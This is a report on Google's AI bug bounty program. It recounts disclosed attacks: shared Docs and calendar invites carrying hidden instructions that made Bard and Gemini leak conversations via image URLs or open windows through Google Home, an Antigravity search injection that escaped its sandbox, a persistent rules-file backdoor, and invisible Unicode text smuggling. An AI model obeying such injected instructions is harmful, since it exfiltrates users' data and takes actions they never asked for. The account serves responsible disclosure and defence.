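The AI VRP appears to have stayed open during the October pause, which applied only to the open-source program. Google encouraged researchers to submit their findings to its other bounties. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, notes that Google already sends reports about open-source code closely linked to its AI products to the AI VRP. The pause may therefore have increased the number of reports the AI VRP receives, though Google has released no 2026 figures for the program. Attacks on a live assistant may be harder to mass-produce than guesses about public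 source code, because the researcher has to show an effect on a test account.

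## Bugs that researchers reported, and reports that Google declined

Many of the AI flaws researchers have reported to Google combine an indirect prompt injection with an ordinary feature, such as displaying an image or searching for a file. The researchers' published accounts explain the attacks well, but they don't fairly represent how Google treats reports, because people tend to write up their best finds and worst disputes.

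### A shared document that leaked a conversation

In September 2023 Google let Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, read users' email and documents. Johann Rehberger, Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake developed an attack on this feature, and Rehberger describes the attack in Embrace the Red's *Hacking Google Bard*.

The attacker shares a Google Doc that contains instructions for Bard. When the victim asks Bard about the document, Bard follows the instructions and writes the opening words of the victim's conversation into the web address of an image. The victim's browser automatically tries to load the image, which sends the address, and the words in it, to the attacker's server.

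Google's content security policy, a list of sites from which the page could load images, at first blocked the attack. But the list included broad Google domains where anyone can run small programs through a service called Apps Script. Rehberger wrote one that saved the incoming text. He needed ten attempts to get the wording of the instructions right.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 19 September. When he asked about it on 19 October, Google confirmed that it had fixed the problem. He could not tell exactly what the company had changed. The list of permitted sites was the same and Bard still displayed images, so he suspected that Google now filtered data out of image addresses. That would block one way of sending data out without stopping the injection itself. He does not mention a reward. The fix came a week before Google published its AI criteria, but under the 2025 rules the attack would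 count as data exfiltration if the conversation was sensitive.

### Ordinary and AI-specific bugs at the 2023 event

Thacker also took part in the 2023 bugSWAT event with Roni Carta and Justin Gardner. They took the top three places and earned $50,000, more than half of what Google paid there. Carta (2024) describes four of their findings in *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000*.

| Finding | Type | Reward |
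|---|---|---|
| Bard described other users' images | Ordinary access flaw | Not stated |
| Repeated signatures slowed Google Cloud's servers | Ordinary denial of service | $1,000, plus a $5,000 bonus |
| A signing key stood in the source code | Ordinary coding mistake | $1,000 |
| Bard leaked a user's email | AI-specific | $20,000, plus a $1,337 bonus |

When a user uploaded an image, the browser sent Bard the location of the stored file. Thacker replaced that location with one from another account, and Bard described the other user's picture because the server did not check who owned the file. Bard could also read any text in the picture, which made the flaw more harmful. An attacker would still have had to learn the file's location.

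The second flaw was in the Google Cloud Console, which was part of the event because it had new AI features. Google signed the console's requests so that outsiders could not alter them, but the signature did not cover the signature field itself. Carta could therefore repeat the field as often as he liked, and the server appeared to check every copy. A request with ten copies took about 0.9 seconds and one with a million took 109 seconds. The team got Google's permission before testing at that scale.

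The team found the third bug when Thacker asked how Google produced the signatures. An engineer looked it up and discovered that the secret key was a readable sentence written into the code. Google's staff debated in front of the team whether to pay for a weakness that an outsider probably could not exploit, and decided to pay.

The email leak used the same image trick as Rehberger's attack. The team put their server on Google Cloud, where customers' addresses were on the list of permitted sites. Bard then refused requests that mentioned that domain, so they used a Google redirect link and disguised part of the address. In Carta's demonstration, the account holder typed the request, so a real attacker would also have needed a way to deliver it, such as Rehberger's shared document.

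This one AI-specific bug accounted for three quarters of the $28,337 that Carta itemizes. Its $20,000 base reward exceeded the abuse program's $13,337 maximum, so Google presumably used security rates or special rates for the event. Carta learned afterward that Thacker, Rehberger and Greshake had found a similar flaw at about the same time. Neither account explains how Google applied its rule of paying only the first reporter.

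### A calendar invitation that opened a window

By 2025 Gemini could control household devices as well as read email. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant. They used only their own accounts and assumed an attacker who knew the victim's email address but had no special expertise in attacking AI.

Their smart-home attack had four steps:

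1. The attacker sends a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. The title imitates the end of a list of events, so that what follows looks like a new command.
2. The invitation appears in the victim's calendar. Under permissive settings, the victim does not have to accept it.
3. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming events, and Gemini reads the title.
4. The instructions tell Gemini to wait until the victim says something like "thanks", and then to open a window through Google Home.

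The wait in the fourth step got around one of Google's safeguards. Gemini has a central model that calls separate agents for the calendar, the home and other tasks, and Google did not let these agents call one another. But the calendar agent passed its output, including the malicious title, back to the central model, which could call the home agent on the next turn. Other invitations got Gemini to turn on a boiler or the lights. On Android, the researchers got Gemini to start a Zoom call that showed the victim on video, and to send the titles of the victim's meetings to an outside server.

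Nassi and colleagues rated 14 attack scenarios with a method adapted from a car-security standard. To estimate likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3 for factors such as the equipment, skill and preparation an attacker would need. By their description, most of the attacks would average 2.5, and 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". They combined this likelihood with the worst harm the attack could do to the victim's money, daily life, safety or privacy. They rated opening a window as a critical risk because someone could then photograph the victim at home. They rated the danger of a burglar climbing in as severe, one step below critical.

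The researchers classed 73% of the threats as high to critical. Their list has ten out of 14 at that level, or 71%, and only counting the Zoom attack twice, once for each way of delivering it, gives 73%. More importantly, the ratings do not measure how often an attack worked, and the researchers give no success rates. They also relied on an earlier demonstration by Rehberger for the disinformation scenario, and described a self-spreading worm only as something attackers could build.

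The team reported its findings on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defenses. It added classifiers that filter out malicious instructions, better detection of suspicious links, and confirmation requests for sensitive actions. Google says Gemini may now ask before it deletes a calendar event, for example. Google reran the original attacks and many variations to check the fixes. It thanked the researchers but called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded them on video against live products.

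Nassi and colleagues estimated that their recommended defenses, which overlap with Google's, would reduce every risk to medium or lower. But they put the attacks' likelihood with those defenses at about 1.17, just below the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One extra point on any of the six scores behind that figure would make the attacks "moderately likely" and return the most harmful ones to high risk.

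The researchers do not mention a reward. The attack appears to have been in scope under the 2023 criteria, and opening a window would count as a rogue action under the later rules.

### Paid reports in 2026

Google released Antigravity, a programming tool with a built-in AI agent, on 18 November 2025. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a flaw in the tool that earned a bounty. RCE, or remote code execution, means an attacker can run programs on someone else's computer.

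Antigravity's file search passed the agent's search text to another program without checking it. If the text began with a hyphen, that program treated it as an option, and one option runs a chosen program on every file found. Instructions hidden in a downloaded source file could get the agent to create a file of commands and then run a search that executed them. Antigravity's Secure Mode was supposed to confine commands, but the search ran before those restrictions applied.

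Lisichkin, of Pillar Security, reported the flaw to the AI VRP on 7 January 2026. Google accepted the report on 24 January, marked the flaw as fixed on 28 February and awarded a bounty on 26 March. Lisichkin does not give the amount. The first demonstration used direct prompt injection, which is out of scope by itself. Google probably accepted the report because the faulty search would work the same way whoever wrote the instructions. The attack best fits the "rogue actions" category.

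Google also paid for reports of ordinary web flaws in AI products. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) describes a cross-site scripting flaw in an online programming environment with AI features. An old help page bundled with the software would run code from the link that opened it, so an attacker who knew a victim's workspace ID could use such a link to run code in that workspace.

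### Antigravity reports that Google already knew about

Google declined several other Antigravity reports. *Forced Descent* (2025), by the security company Mindgard, describes an attack that the company found within a day of the product's release. A malicious project contains a file of rules for the agent, and Antigravity instructs its agent to follow such rules without exception. When the user types anything, even "hi", the agent copies the attacker's configuration file into a folder shared by all projects. Antigravity then runs the attacker's commands every time it starts, even after the user reinstalls it. The attack requires the user to mark the project as trusted, but the agent only works in trusted projects.

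Mindgard reported this on 19 November 2025. Two days later Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and said it already knew about the issue, which ruled out a reward. Mindgard replied that the attack matched neither of the two problems on Google's list of known issues, which were data theft and commands that the agent ran automatically. For the second, Google asked researchers to report any attack that worked with automatic execution turned off, as Mindgard's did. Google reopened the report the same day.

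On 25 November Mindgard noticed that Google had widened the entry on data theft without telling Mindgard. Mindgard had reason to complain, because the list affects who gets paid, and even the wider entry did not describe a lasting backdoor. But Mindgard published the attack that day, only six days after reporting it and while the report was open again. Google then sent the bug to the product team. Google initially thought the flaw was not severe enough for a reward, but left the decision to the VRP panel.

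Google similarly declined Adam Swanda's report of another Antigravity attack. Swanda objected that the known issue Google cited was a different one, in a post reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025). According to Embrace the Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Google began publishing its list only after researchers had started sending reports. Rehberger had reported some of the same flaws in May 2025 to Windsurf, the company whose code Google licensed for Antigravity. He guessed that the release had surprised Google's security team.

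Refusing to pay for known flaws keeps Google from paying many people for the same discovery, but the rule is harder to defend when researchers cannot find out what Google already knows until they have done the work. Willison (2025), a developer who writes about prompt injection, noted that Google was working on fixes for the listed issues, but PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* criticized Google for relying on a disclaimer about the risks. In June 2026, *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) still described a way to steal data from Antigravity by hiding instructions in the title of a web page.

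### Invisible characters in Gemini

The security company FireTail reported a different weakness on 18 September 2025. Unicode, the standard for digital text, includes "tag" characters that most programs do not display but a language model can read. vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* describes a calendar event with a title that users saw as "Meeting" but Gemini read as "Meeting. It is optional." Longer hidden text changed the organizer, description and link that Gemini gave the user. The attack worked even if the victim did not accept the invitation.

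Google took no action. It argued that the attack "can only result in social engineering", or deceiving a person, according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* took this to mean that users were responsible. FireTail disclosed the attack publicly, and Cybersecurity News reported its finding that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not.

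Google's reason fits the calendar demonstration, since the victim still has to believe the false details or follow the link, but it doesn't fit the underlying weakness, which can be exploited without the user believing anything false. Embrace the Red describes how Rehberger, who says he first reported the weakness "back in the Bard days", used the same invisible characters to make Antigravity download and run a program.

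Google has also paid for a flaw whose only effect is to deceive people. ndevtk received $500 for showing that the Gmail app's font could make an outside address look like one at google.com, even though Google classed the behavior as working as intended. The calendar entry that FireTail planted might have counted as context manipulation under the AI VRP, which opened 18 days after FireTail's report.

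### Public keys that gave access to Gemini

Google reversed its position on another report within a week. The report concerned API keys, which are strings of characters that identify a developer's project to an online service. Google had long told developers that they could put the keys for services such as Maps in the public code of their websites. Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* showed that this was no longer safe, because turning on Gemini for a project silently gave its existing unrestricted keys access to Gemini as well. A stranger could copy a key from the website and use it to read files stored through Gemini and run up charges.

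Leon's company, Truffle Security, searched a large public archive of web pages and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. Some belonged to financial institutions and security companies, and some to Google. Truffle sent its report on 21 November 2025 to Google's Vulnerability Disclosure Program, not to the AI VRP, and Leon mentions no reward. In the AI VRP, stealing stored files would probably have counted as data exfiltration.

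Google replied on 25 November that the behavior was intended. This had some logic, because developers could restrict their keys, but those who had followed Google's advice had no warning that keys once harmless to publish now had to be kept secret. On 1 December Truffle sent examples from Google's own websites, including a key that had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The next day Google reclassified the report from "Customer Issue" to "Bug" and raised its severity.

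By 12 December Google had begun to block the exposed keys from Gemini. According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), the Gemini API did not begin to reject all unrestricted keys until 19 June 2026, nearly seven months after the report. Google planned to stop accepting the old type of key by September. Meanwhile, developers complained of large unexpected bills, and one reported on Reddit that a key theft had led to $82,000 in charges within 48 hours. These are individual claims, and a thief could have obtained a key in some other way.

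### Researchers' views of triage

Google handled similar flaws at very different speeds. In Embrace the Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*, Rehberger praises the security team for confirming an image-based data leak 22 minutes after he reported it. He found the same type of leak in NotebookLM, a Google tool for asking questions about uploaded documents, as he describes in Embrace the Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps*. He reported it privately in December 2023, and it was still open the following April, when Willison (2024) wrote about it in *Google NotebookLM Data Exfiltration*. Google had already dealt with such a leak in Bard, so the delay suggests that a fix in one product did not quickly reach the others.

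Researchers at the live events were especially positive about their contact with Google. Carta valued being able to ask engineers whether an idea was worth pursuing while the engineers checked the source code. In *We hacked Google's A.I Gemini and leaked its source code*, Carta (2025) writes that the same three researchers later returned to Las Vegas and won the award for most valuable hacker. Another participant, brutecat, writes in *Hacking Google with A.I. for $500,000* that seeing Google's source code at the October 2025 event in Mexico revived their interest in the company's products.

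People who reported from outside these events had a more mixed experience. Nassi and colleagues got a video meeting within two weeks, but they had also contacted Google employees directly. Leon called the first response to Truffle's report frustrating, then praised the team for taking the problem seriously once it had evidence from Google's own sites. Truffle and Mindgard got Google to reconsider by contesting its first answer, which took extra work and detailed knowledge of Google's rules or systems.
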